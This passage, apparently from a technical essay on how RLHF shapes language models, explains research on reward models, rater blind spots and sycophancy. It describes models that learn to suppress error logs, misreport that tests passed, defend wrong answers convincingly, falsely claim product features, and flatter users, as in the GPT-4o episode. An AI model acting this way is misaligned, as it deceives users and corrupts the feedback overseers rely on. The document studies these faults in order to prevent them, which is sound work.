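If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, normal logging is worth (11 − 4)/2, or 3.5 points on average. Suppressing errors is actually worth (11 − 5)/2, or 3 points, but the rater sees it as worth (11 − 2)/2, or 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to suppress errors. No rater was careless, and more ratings would not change the result.

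A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these values, suppressing errors is no longer worthwhile for the agent once the rater puts the probability that a silent log conceals a failure above 5/6 (about 83%). But suspicion can produce a different fault. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, for 1 point. Doing so leaves a silent log, which a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values at −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, which the rater can see. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that usually fails so that its log will not look suspicious.

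Lang and colleagues call these two faults deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better and causes raters to overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse but causes raters to underestimate it less. They prove that when raters' partial view leads training to a suboptimal policy, at least one of these faults must occur. The proof starts from an identity:

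apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation.

If training ranks a worse policy above the best one, the worse policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy, because those are the only two terms in the equation that separate apparent value from true value. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and it also applies to DPO.

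A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four small settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, and obtained the best policy in three. They did not in the fourth, the half-and-half CUDA example above, because even a correct model of the rater's beliefs left more than one reward function consistent with the ratings. In practice, raters' beliefs differ, and nobody knows them precisely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more general theory of such belief models.

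The invented assistant's misreported test results (fault 3) involve the same difficulty. Its developer could add tool-using sessions to the sampling frame so that the sample contains the fault, but a rater who reads only the final message would see a confident report that all tests passed and approve it.

### Training that makes errors harder to see

Training a policy on human approval can change how accurately raters judge its outputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students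 with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies. One used a general reward model built from users' votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and the other used a reward model built from judgements of this task. No large set of human ratings existed for the programs, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

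| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, the outputs were little or no more correct than before. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators then had a 58.5% error rate on a choice between two answers, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not reduced their effort.

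After RLHF, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Before, a model might argue for one option and end by supporting the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators tended to run tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

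When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same training method worked with a better one. The models were small even for 2024, at about seven billion parameters, and the time limits gave evaluators little time to check. The programming reward also made it almost inevitable that some programs would pass easy tests without being correct. The reading result with the Chatbot Arena reward is the hardest to dismiss, because developers do use votes of that kind.

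*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined whether such a policy loses track of the truth or merely stops reporting it. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The paper studied a shopping assistant that had information about products, while its users could directly see only the prices. Each user wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support in a phone. When the assistant had no information about the feature, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for immediate user satisfaction claimed that the feature was present in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before that training. When the assistant's information showed that the feature was absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

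The estimates of what the model "believed" come from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. After training, these estimates tracked the truth much better than the model's claims did. The result depends on treating those probabilities as beliefs and on another language model's classification of the claims. But it fits the incentive well, because a shopper who rates the conversation before the phone arrives can base the rating only on what the model promised.

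### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval had a similar effect in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, explains that OpenAI was already combining several reward signals to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

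The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its deployment evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

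OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After seeing this behaviour, the company changed the system prompt on Sunday as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

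In the shorter post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before deployment. Measuring long-term satisfaction could add new information, because someone who acts on bad advice may later regret liking it. Adding more test users would not be enough by itself. The trial users liked the model, so a larger trial with the same questions would probably have measured the same preference more precisely.

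OpenAI's later commitments address this better because each gives the company a way to reject a model that people like. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. Its account of the causes is still an early assessment, and it published no measurements of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

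### Correcting an AI judge with human ratings

Language models used as cheaper substitutes for human judges have their own biases, such as preferring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. They can also give way under pressure. Wu tested 15 models as judges, then explicitly pressured them to abandon the preferences they had just stated. The median rate of giving way was 91% across the 13 models with a clean comparison.

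A developer can estimate an AI judge's bias and subtract it if people also rate a random sample of the kind of pairs it compares. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers to prompts that state a false belief. In each pair, one answer agrees with the belief and the other corrects it, and the judge chooses the agreeing answer 68% of the time. People and the judge then both rate another 500 random pairs from the same source. On these, the judge chooses the agreeing answer 69% of the time and people choose it 61% of the time, so the judge's estimated bias is 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 68% gives a corrected estimate that people would choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time.

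This is more precise than using the 500 human ratings alone. If the judge and the people disagree on 50 of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the human ratings. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1,100 human ratings. The benefit grows as the judge and the people agree more often, because their differences then vary less from pair to pair. The subset has to be random, or the developer has to reweight it. If people rated only the easy pairs, the correction would miss any bias that appears mainly on difficult ones.

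Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to training. Their adaptation of DPO starts with the usual training loss, using the judge's labels, and subtracts an estimate of the error that those labels introduce:

corrected loss = average loss on AI-rated pairs − average of (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label) on human-rated pairs.

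If the human-rated answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-rated ones. This works only if both models could plausibly have produced the same answers.

In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. On a summarisation task, ordinary DPO with the mixed labels produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 65% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 79%, close to the 80% that ordinary DPO achieved with every original label. However, random flips are noise, so these experiments are weaker evidence about a judge that consistently favours one kind of answer. A more realistic test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The corrected method again beat ordinary DPO, by 79% to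 72%, but fell further short of the 84% achieved with all of the larger model's labels.

The correction moves the judge towards human opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. In the invented example, the agreeing answer is wrong in every pair, so a perfectly accurate judge would never choose it. The correction only lowers the rate at which the judge chooses it from 68% to 60%, because it was designed to recover the human preference, which is 60%.

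The same arithmetic could also correct human ratings if the developer had reliably correct labels for a random subset of pairs. Given enough time, specialists could supply these for drug doses or false medical beliefs. The developer could have them label a few hundred pairs and use those labels to adjust many thousands of cheaper ratings. This does not help with questions that the specialists get wrong or whose answers they cannot check.

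### Helping raters find errors

The most direct way to address these problems is to give raters more help. A second model can point out possible errors in an answer, write test cases for a program, or divide a long task into parts that a person can check. Two models can also debate an answer, and a person then decides between them.

Imperfect critiques can still change the outcome of training. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer a response that agrees with a user's false statement, and a quarter of them change their minds after reading a critique that identifies the error. The share who prefer agreement falls to 45%. The reward model goes from favoring agreement by 0.41 to favoring correction by about 0.20, and additional ratings now strengthen the right conclusion. If only a tenth of them changed their minds, 54% would still prefer agreement, and additional ratings would still reinforce the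 error.

Critics also raise false alarms, which matter most when errors are rare. If 5 answers in 100 contain an error, a critic that catches 80% of errors and also flags 10% of correct answers will flag 4 bad answers and about 10 good ones. Raters who trust every flag will reject many correct answers, but if they learn to ignore the flags, they will miss the errors again.

Evidence from Wen and colleagues suggests that tools alone may not be enough to catch these errors. Their programming evaluators could run the code and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, yet approved more of the incorrect ones. The researchers also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on programs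 from their own RLHF-trained model.

A method of assisting raters may catch obvious or planted errors but miss errors that have survived training against human approval. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of assisted rating had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues had done so with model-written critiques. A fair trial would compare raters with and without help on outputs from the fully trained policy, and count correct answers rejected as well as wrong ones approved. If the developer then trains on the assisted ratings, the trial needs repeating, because the new policy will have learned to produce whatever the assisted raters approve.

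Raters also need help that matches the reason for their mistake. A conversion table would reveal the wrong drug doses, and the tool's log would reveal the failed tests. A critique can supply the missing fact to the user who thinks antibiotics cure colds, but a rater who enjoys being agreed with may read it and still choose the agreeable answer. In that case, the developer would have to ask raters which answer is more accurate, separately from which one they prefer.

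## How a reward model extends ratings to outputs nobody rated

Even accurate ratings apply directly only to the outputs that people examined. The reward model scores all the others while the policy trains. Those scores are useful only if the ratings contain the information needed to produce them, and a large number of ratings doesn't guarantee that.

### Which comparisons determine a score

Suppose that a reward model scores answers on two features, tone and accuracy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

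score = (tone weight × tone) + (accuracy weight × accuracy).

A linear reward model might score an answer as a weighted sum of its tone (1 if friendly, 0 if unfriendly) and its accuracy. The developer fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. If both answers in every pair are equally accurate, accuracy cancels out of the difference. When raters choose the friendly answer over the unfriendly one 73% of the time, the fitted tone weight is 1, but accuracy weights of 10, 0 and −10 all predict the same choices. Even with a million more such pairs, the accuracy weight would still depend on the model's starting parameters and the fitting method. That weight would affect the ranking once the policy produced answers that differed in accuracy.

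A similar problem arises when two features always vary together. If the friendlier answer is also the more accurate one in every pair, and by the same amount, the ratings determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 on tone and 1 on accuracy then fit the ratings exactly as well as weights of 2 and 0. But when a friendly wrong answer is compared with a curt correct one, the equal weights produce a tie, while weights of 2 and 0 put the friendly wrong answer two points ahead, which corresponds to an 88% preference for it.

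Pairs that differ only in accuracy make it possible to estimate the weight on accuracy separately from the weight on tone. Suppose both true weights are 1, and that of 3,000 pairs, 30 differ only in accuracy and the rest only in tone. The 95% margin of error is about 0.08 for the tone weight but 0.8 for the accuracy weight. With 300 pairs that differ only in accuracy, the margin for accuracy would fall to about 0.26.

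Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for linear rewards. With d features and n comparisons, the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences of the rated pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

√( (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The constant grows quickly with the possible size of the scores, because raters choose a far better answer nearly every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The guarantee covers only the kinds of difference found in the rated pairs.

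Shared features also let a few ratings correct many outputs. Suppose the reward model represents every wrong unit conversion with a single feature. Ratings of answers about recipes and road distances would then lower the scores of the invented assistant's wrong drug doses (fault 2), even if no dose appeared in the sample. If the reward model represented wrong doses separately, those ratings would not affect the doses' scores. Raters' mistakes spread the same way. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user (fault 4), such answers also score higher on subjects that no rater saw.

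In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated policies with and without features shared between answers. In one simulation, 100 possible answers were combinations of 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50, which did not include the best answer. Both DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model still made the best answer more probable, even while the preferred answers in the data became less probable. In another simulation, 500 answers had no features in common, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although nothing in the data showed whether those answers were good.

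### How errors grow when the policy changes

A reward model can be accurate on the rated sample and still mislead training, because training changes how often the policy produces each output. Write μ for the policy that produced the rated outputs, π for the new policy, and e(y) for the squared difference between the score of output y and its true reward. The coverage ratio C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) over all outputs. The mean squared error under the new policy is then

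Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ [π(y)/μ(y)] μ(y) e(y) ≤ C × Σ μ(y) e(y).

The last sum is the mean squared error on outputs from the sampled policy, so changing the policy can multiply the error by at most C. If π produces an output that μ never does, C is infinite and the inequality does not limit the error.

Suppose the reward model scores every output correctly except one, which the sampled policy produces 0.1% of the time and whose score is one point too high. The mean squared error is 0.001. If the new policy produces this output 20% of the time, the coverage ratio is 200 and the mean squared error rises to 0.2. This equals the limit because the only wrong score belongs to the output whose frequency rose the most.

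Policy training can easily cause such a rise. Suppose the output is truly 0.1 points better than all the others and the tilt strength β is 5. With an accurate score, training would raise its frequency from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and with the extra point, to about 20%. The error in the score makes the output common, so training tends to move the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. In overoptimisation, this shift goes so far that true quality falls while the score still rises.

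Song and colleagues also bound how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. The trained policy is the best available according to the reward model. If some other policy is truly better, the reward model must underrate that policy's outputs, overrate the trained policy's outputs, or both, and the loss is at most the sum of the two errors. To estimate them, the proof pairs an output from the best policy with one from the trained policy. Each may be up to C times as common as it was in the sample, so the mean squared error for pairs can grow by a factor of C², and its square root by a factor of C. If ε is the mean squared error on the sample, this gives

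loss ≤ constant × C × √ε.

For a ratio C of 200 and an error ε of 0.001, C√ε is about 6.3 points. A lead of that size corresponds to a preference of more than 99%, so the guarantee is almost useless here. The actual loss may be far smaller than this worst case, but the small error on the sample does not establish that.

### Why DPO needs broader coverage

DPO has no separate reward model, so the policy's own probabilities serve as the scores. It is an offline contrastive method, which means it trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. In online RLHF, as Song and colleagues use the term, the policy generates new outputs during training and the reward model scores them. Neither method requires new human ratings, but only online RLHF scores the policy's current outputs.

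Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The starting policy gives the first two half the time each and never gives the third. Raters compare the first two and have no preference. How well a policy fits these ratings under DPO depends only on the ratio between its probabilities for those two answers. A policy that gives the three answers 50%, 50% and 0% of the time therefore fits perfectly, but so does one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90% of the time, even though nobody has rated the third answer.

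Song and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if DPO also learns the absolute level of the rewards almost correctly. In the same example, suppose that the rewards implied by the policy are 0.05 points too low for both rated answers. At β = 1, their probabilities fall from 50% to about 47.6% each, and the third answer gets the remaining 4.9%. At β = 5, it gets 22%. Its starting probability was zero, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is infinite. A real language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, which makes the divergence finite, but probability can still shift to the unrated answer. The proof shows that such a policy is compatible with accurate learning on the sample, not that DPO will usually find one.

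DPO needs global coverage to rule out this failure. Global coverage means that the ratio stays below some limit for every possible policy. In effect, the starting policy must give every possible output a reasonable probability. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is also sufficient for the loss bound above.

Online RLHF needs less because its KL penalty applies to outputs the policy generates during training, so if the policy starts giving the third answer, it incurs the penalty. Suppose the developer limits scores to between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the training objective as the starting policy, which incurs no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in score, which is at most 2R, so its KL divergence is at most 2Rβ. The coverage ratio then only has to be reasonable for policies within that divergence of the starting policy.

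That ratio can still be very large. The move from 0.1% to 20% in the earlier example has a KL divergence of only 0.88 but a coverage ratio of 200. With scores between −1 and 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective can multiply an output's probability by up to e^(2β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 5. Online RLHF therefore has a better guarantee than DPO, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as β increases.

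Song and colleagues tested this explanation with a modified form of DPO called HyPO. It uses the same comparisons but also samples outputs from the policy during training and penalises their divergence from the starting policy, which requires no extra ratings. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still below that of online RLHF. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better to new outputs.

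### Pessimistic scores

Even a separate reward model can fail when a single mistaken rating determines an important weight. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers and two features. If the answers respond to a medical question, the features could be whether an answer guesses a diagnosis, worth −1 point, and whether it names a source, worth 0.1 points.

| Answer | Guesses a diagnosis | Names a source | True reward | Comparisons out of n |
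|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | n − 1, all with B |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 | n − 1 with A, one with C |
| C | No | No | 0 | One, with B |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 | None |

Only the single comparison between B and C contains information about guessing. C is truly better by one point, so the rater has a 27% chance of picking B. If the rater does, the best fit gives guessing a positive weight, and the policy with the highest score gives answer A or B, which is at least one point worse than D. More comparisons between A and B cannot correct this, so the average loss stays above 0.1 points however large n is.

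A pessimistic fit avoids this by scoring each policy at the lowest value reasonably consistent with the ratings, rather than the most likely one. The many comparisons between A and B precisely measure the value of naming a source, so the lowest plausible score for D is close to its true reward of 0.1. The plausible scores for A and B extend far below zero because they depend on the poorly measured weight for guessing. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses D, or possibly C when there are few ratings, and its loss approaches zero as n grows. It can choose D even though nobody rated it, because the ratings covered the feature that distinguishes D from C.

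The general proof uses a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. When the set contains them, the chosen policy's true value is at least its worst-case score over the set. The method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score, so this score is at least as high as the best policy's. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its worst-case score. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the ratings cover the best policy's features. The ratings do not have to cover the features of bad policies, which receive low scores. Zhu and colleagues also prove that for rewards of this kind, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

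Finding the lowest plausible score may be impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues argue that their result helps justify the KL penalty, which also discourages the policy from moving to outputs with little data. Song and colleagues doubt that the penalty is strong enough to do this. The four-answer example supports their doubt. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, switching to A alone has a KL divergence of only log 2 (about 0.7). The penalty depends on how unusual an output is under the starting policy, and A is common even though its feature is poorly measured.

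A pessimistic method can also reject every available answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a case in which every prompt has two possible answers. The first is acceptable on every prompt except possibly one unknown prompt, where the second is acceptable instead. On an unrated prompt, either answer might be the bad one, so a pessimistic method rejects both, even though always choosing the first would be wrong on at most one prompt.

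One method draws several candidate answers from a fixed policy, each either good or bad, and has to pick a good one. It learns to compare answers instead of scoring each separately, then picks the candidate that wins the most comparisons. If it correctly judges every pair with one good and one bad answer, it will pick a good answer whenever there is one, because each good candidate beats all B bad candidates, while a bad candidate can beat at most the other B − 1.

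Hanneke and colleagues prove that this kind of learning is possible exactly when the class of candidate reward functions has a finite alignment dimension. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of winners is consistent with some reward function in the class. If it is infinite, ratings of some pairs may give no information about others, however many pairs people rate. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that the new answers come from the same policy as the rated ones, so it covers unfamiliar prompts but not a policy that has changed.

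### Feature coverage

The coverage ratio is hard to apply to text because it treats every output as separate. A policy seldom writes the same hundred-word answer twice, and a change in its usual wording alone can enormously change its probability of producing a particular text. Feature coverage is less demanding because it requires only that the training sample contain the relevant features in enough combinations, even if no output recurs.

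In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for rewards that are linear in a list of output features. They assume that any new output's features are almost a combination of the feature differences seen in training, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts. The learned policy's loss compared with the best policy then shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Unlike the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, this rate does not depend on the number of features.

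The proof measures how much training depends on any one prompt. If replacing one of the n training prompts hardly changes the policy's performance on any prompt, the policy's average performance on the training prompts must be close to its average on new ones. Feature coverage keeps the change small because the other prompts already contain nearly everything relevant in the replaced one. The guarantee weakens if some features vary little in the sample, since the policy's response to them then depends on few examples.

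Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for every output to a training prompt. Their theorem therefore concerns only whether a policy trained on correct rewards will work on new prompts, not how a reward model learns from comparisons. They tested it in simulations with 24 and 32 features. They warn that people who rely on such guarantees in safety-critical uses could underestimate alignment errors, because real preferences may not be linear.

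The coverage condition is also strong because it applies to every possible prompt. If judging drug doses requires a feature that appears only in dose questions, a random sample of 3,000 prompts will probably miss it, and the remainder for those questions will stay large until the sample includes one. A developer could not infer from a shrinking loss on ordinary prompts that the condition held for doses.

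### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments show that reward models extrapolate, but with very uneven accuracy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports a test in which a reward model picked the preferred response 72.3% of the time on familiar data. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered accuracy to 65.7%, removing about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy only to 70.3%.

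How accurately a reward model scores unrated outputs also depends on its type. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit reward models, which have an added scoring layer, with implicit ones, which calculate scores from a policy's word probabilities, as DPO does. They trained both types on the same comparisons, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which were new subjects for both.

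Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit scores depending more on exact wording. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. With an implicit model, raising the score of one response can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. They also tested the idea that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and found that a model could learn to recognise answers without learning to write them. When the task was to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, an implicit model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but didn't produce a single correct one.

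Reward models can also have difficulty when a prompt asks for an unusual style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in features such as formality and technical detail. Each answer had prompts for which it was the most suitable of the four. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best results were 70% accuracy on pairs (chance is 50%) and 49% at picking the right answer from all four (chance is 25%). Of two models with the same underlying network, the explicit reward model was right on 62.7% of pairs and the DPO model on 55.4%. Language models wrote the answers and prompts, and the researchers inspected only a random 20%, so some apparent errors may reflect unclear test cases.

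*Divergent Paths* (2026) studies reward models for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and separates the effect of a new policy from that of a new kind of task. It measures how often a reward model scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one. For an unfamiliar policy, a reward model trained on attempts by one other policy did so 79.5% of the time. Training on attempts by two policies raised the figure to 83.5%, close to the 86% for familiar policies. All the policies attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from more varied behaviour in the training data. But on benchmarks absent from the training data, the reward model did no better than an untrained version, regardless of how many benchmarks it had trained on.

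This last result is relevant to the invented assistant's misreported test results (fault 3). The assistant's developer collects ratings only from the chat log, so a reward model that scored tool-using sessions would be scoring a kind of task its training ratings didn't cover. Rating more chats would add variety among the chats but no tool-using sessions.

All of these tests measure average accuracy on outputs the experimenters chose in advance, but training could make the policy often produce a kind of output that the reward model always gets wrong.

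### Wrong assumptions and missing features

All the guarantees above assume that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the developer fits. If it doesn't, more ratings can make a wrong score more precise. Suppose the rated answers are between 100 and 300 words long, and raters choose a 300-word answer over a 100-word one 73% of the time. A linear reward fitted to these choices adds one point for every 200 words, so it scores a 3,000-word answer 13.5 points above a 300-word one, even though raters might find the longer answer unbearable. More ratings of 100- to 300-word answers would only measure the slope more accurately. A pessimistic fit would have the same problem, because it allows for uncertainty about the slope but still assumes a straight line.

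Neural networks can represent more complicated relationships, but the theory for them is weaker. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to some non-linear rewards, their bound on the error includes a term that does not disappear as the number of ratings grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

A reward model may also lack a feature that raters care about. If its internal representation barely distinguishes 250 micrograms from 250 milligrams, it will give the two doses almost the same score whatever the raters prefer. It may also learn to predict their choices from a different feature, such as length. If the wrong answer is the shorter one in 80% of pairs, a reward model that scores answers only by length, with longer ones higher, will predict 80% of accurate raters' choices. That would look like a good result on test pairs from the same source. But the policy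 could then raise its score by making wrong answers longer, and length would no longer indicate accuracy.

Real networks learn their features during training, so they may learn a missing one if the ratings provide enough examples. A developer can check for missing features by asking people to compare answers that the reward model scores equally. If people consistently prefer one kind of answer, the reward model is missing something they can see. The check will not reveal differences that the raters cannot see either, such as a tool failure that never appears in the final message.

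## Optimising against the reward model and rating the new outputs

A reward model affects users only through a policy trained on its scores. If it overrates a rare output, training can make that output common. Developers can limit how far training moves the policy, or have people rate the outputs it now produces.

### How the scores reshape the policy

Given a starting policy π₀ and scores r, the KL-penalised training objective has the exact solution

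π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting policy's outputs. To check that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(y) = (1/β) × [log π\*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z].

Putting this expression into the training objective for any policy π makes π₀ cancel and leaves

objective = (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)].

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

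Shapira and colleagues use this solution to predict which behaviours training makes more common. Let g(y) be 1 if an output shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false statement, and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the rate of the behaviour is the starting policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting rate gives

change in rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's outputs, is positive when g and e^(βr) tend to be high together. If p is the starting rate, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among outputs that show the behaviour and m₀ the average among the rest, the same formula becomes

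change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The behaviour therefore grows exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀.

In the invented assistant, fault 4 is agreement with users' false statements. Suppose the starting policy agrees in 10% of its answers to such users, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^β. A one-point advantage means that 73% of raters prefer agreement. If 60% prefer it, as assumed earlier, the advantage is 0.41 points.

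| Tilt strength β | Agreement with a 1-point advantage | Agreement with a 0.41-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 20% |
| 4 | 86% | 36% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, and only the strength of the training changes. The factor p(1 − p) also means that training has little agreement to amplify in a policy that hardly ever agrees. If the policy started at 0.1% agreement instead of 10%, a one-point advantage would raise agreement to only about 5% at β = 4.

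When β is small, whether training raises or lowers agreement depends on the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections. When β is large, a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose corrections all score 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, perhaps especially flattering ones, score 4. Agreeing answers then average only 0.04. At β = 1, training reduces agreement slightly, from 10% to 9.4%. At β = 2, it raises agreement to 56%, and nearly all of those answers are the high-scoring kind. A developer who tried gentle training first and saw agreement fall would be wrong to expect stronger training to reduce it further.

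### Reward gaps and a penalty for agreement

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show directly which kind raters prefer, so the gap in scores comes from these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the average score gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these pairs.

This average can differ from what most raters prefer. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the false belief is obviously dangerous. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because the strong preference in a few pairs outweighs the mild preference in the rest. The average score therefore slightly favours correction.

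Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up ratings from users, like those OpenAI added before the GPT-4o update, come from the people who wrote the prompts. The conjecture is plausible, but the researchers do not test it.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a wrong user belief to factual questions. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

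They then drew N answers per prompt from an ordinary policy and kept the one with the highest score. Larger values of N produced more agreement on prompts where the earlier scores had favoured agreement, and less on the rest. The measured gap predicted the direction of the change, even though it was measured on answers from a different model. Most prompts favoured correction, so optimisation does not increase agreement everywhere. But one reward model can make the fault worse on some questions while reducing it on others, and an average over all questions could hide this.

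Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt that states a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀),

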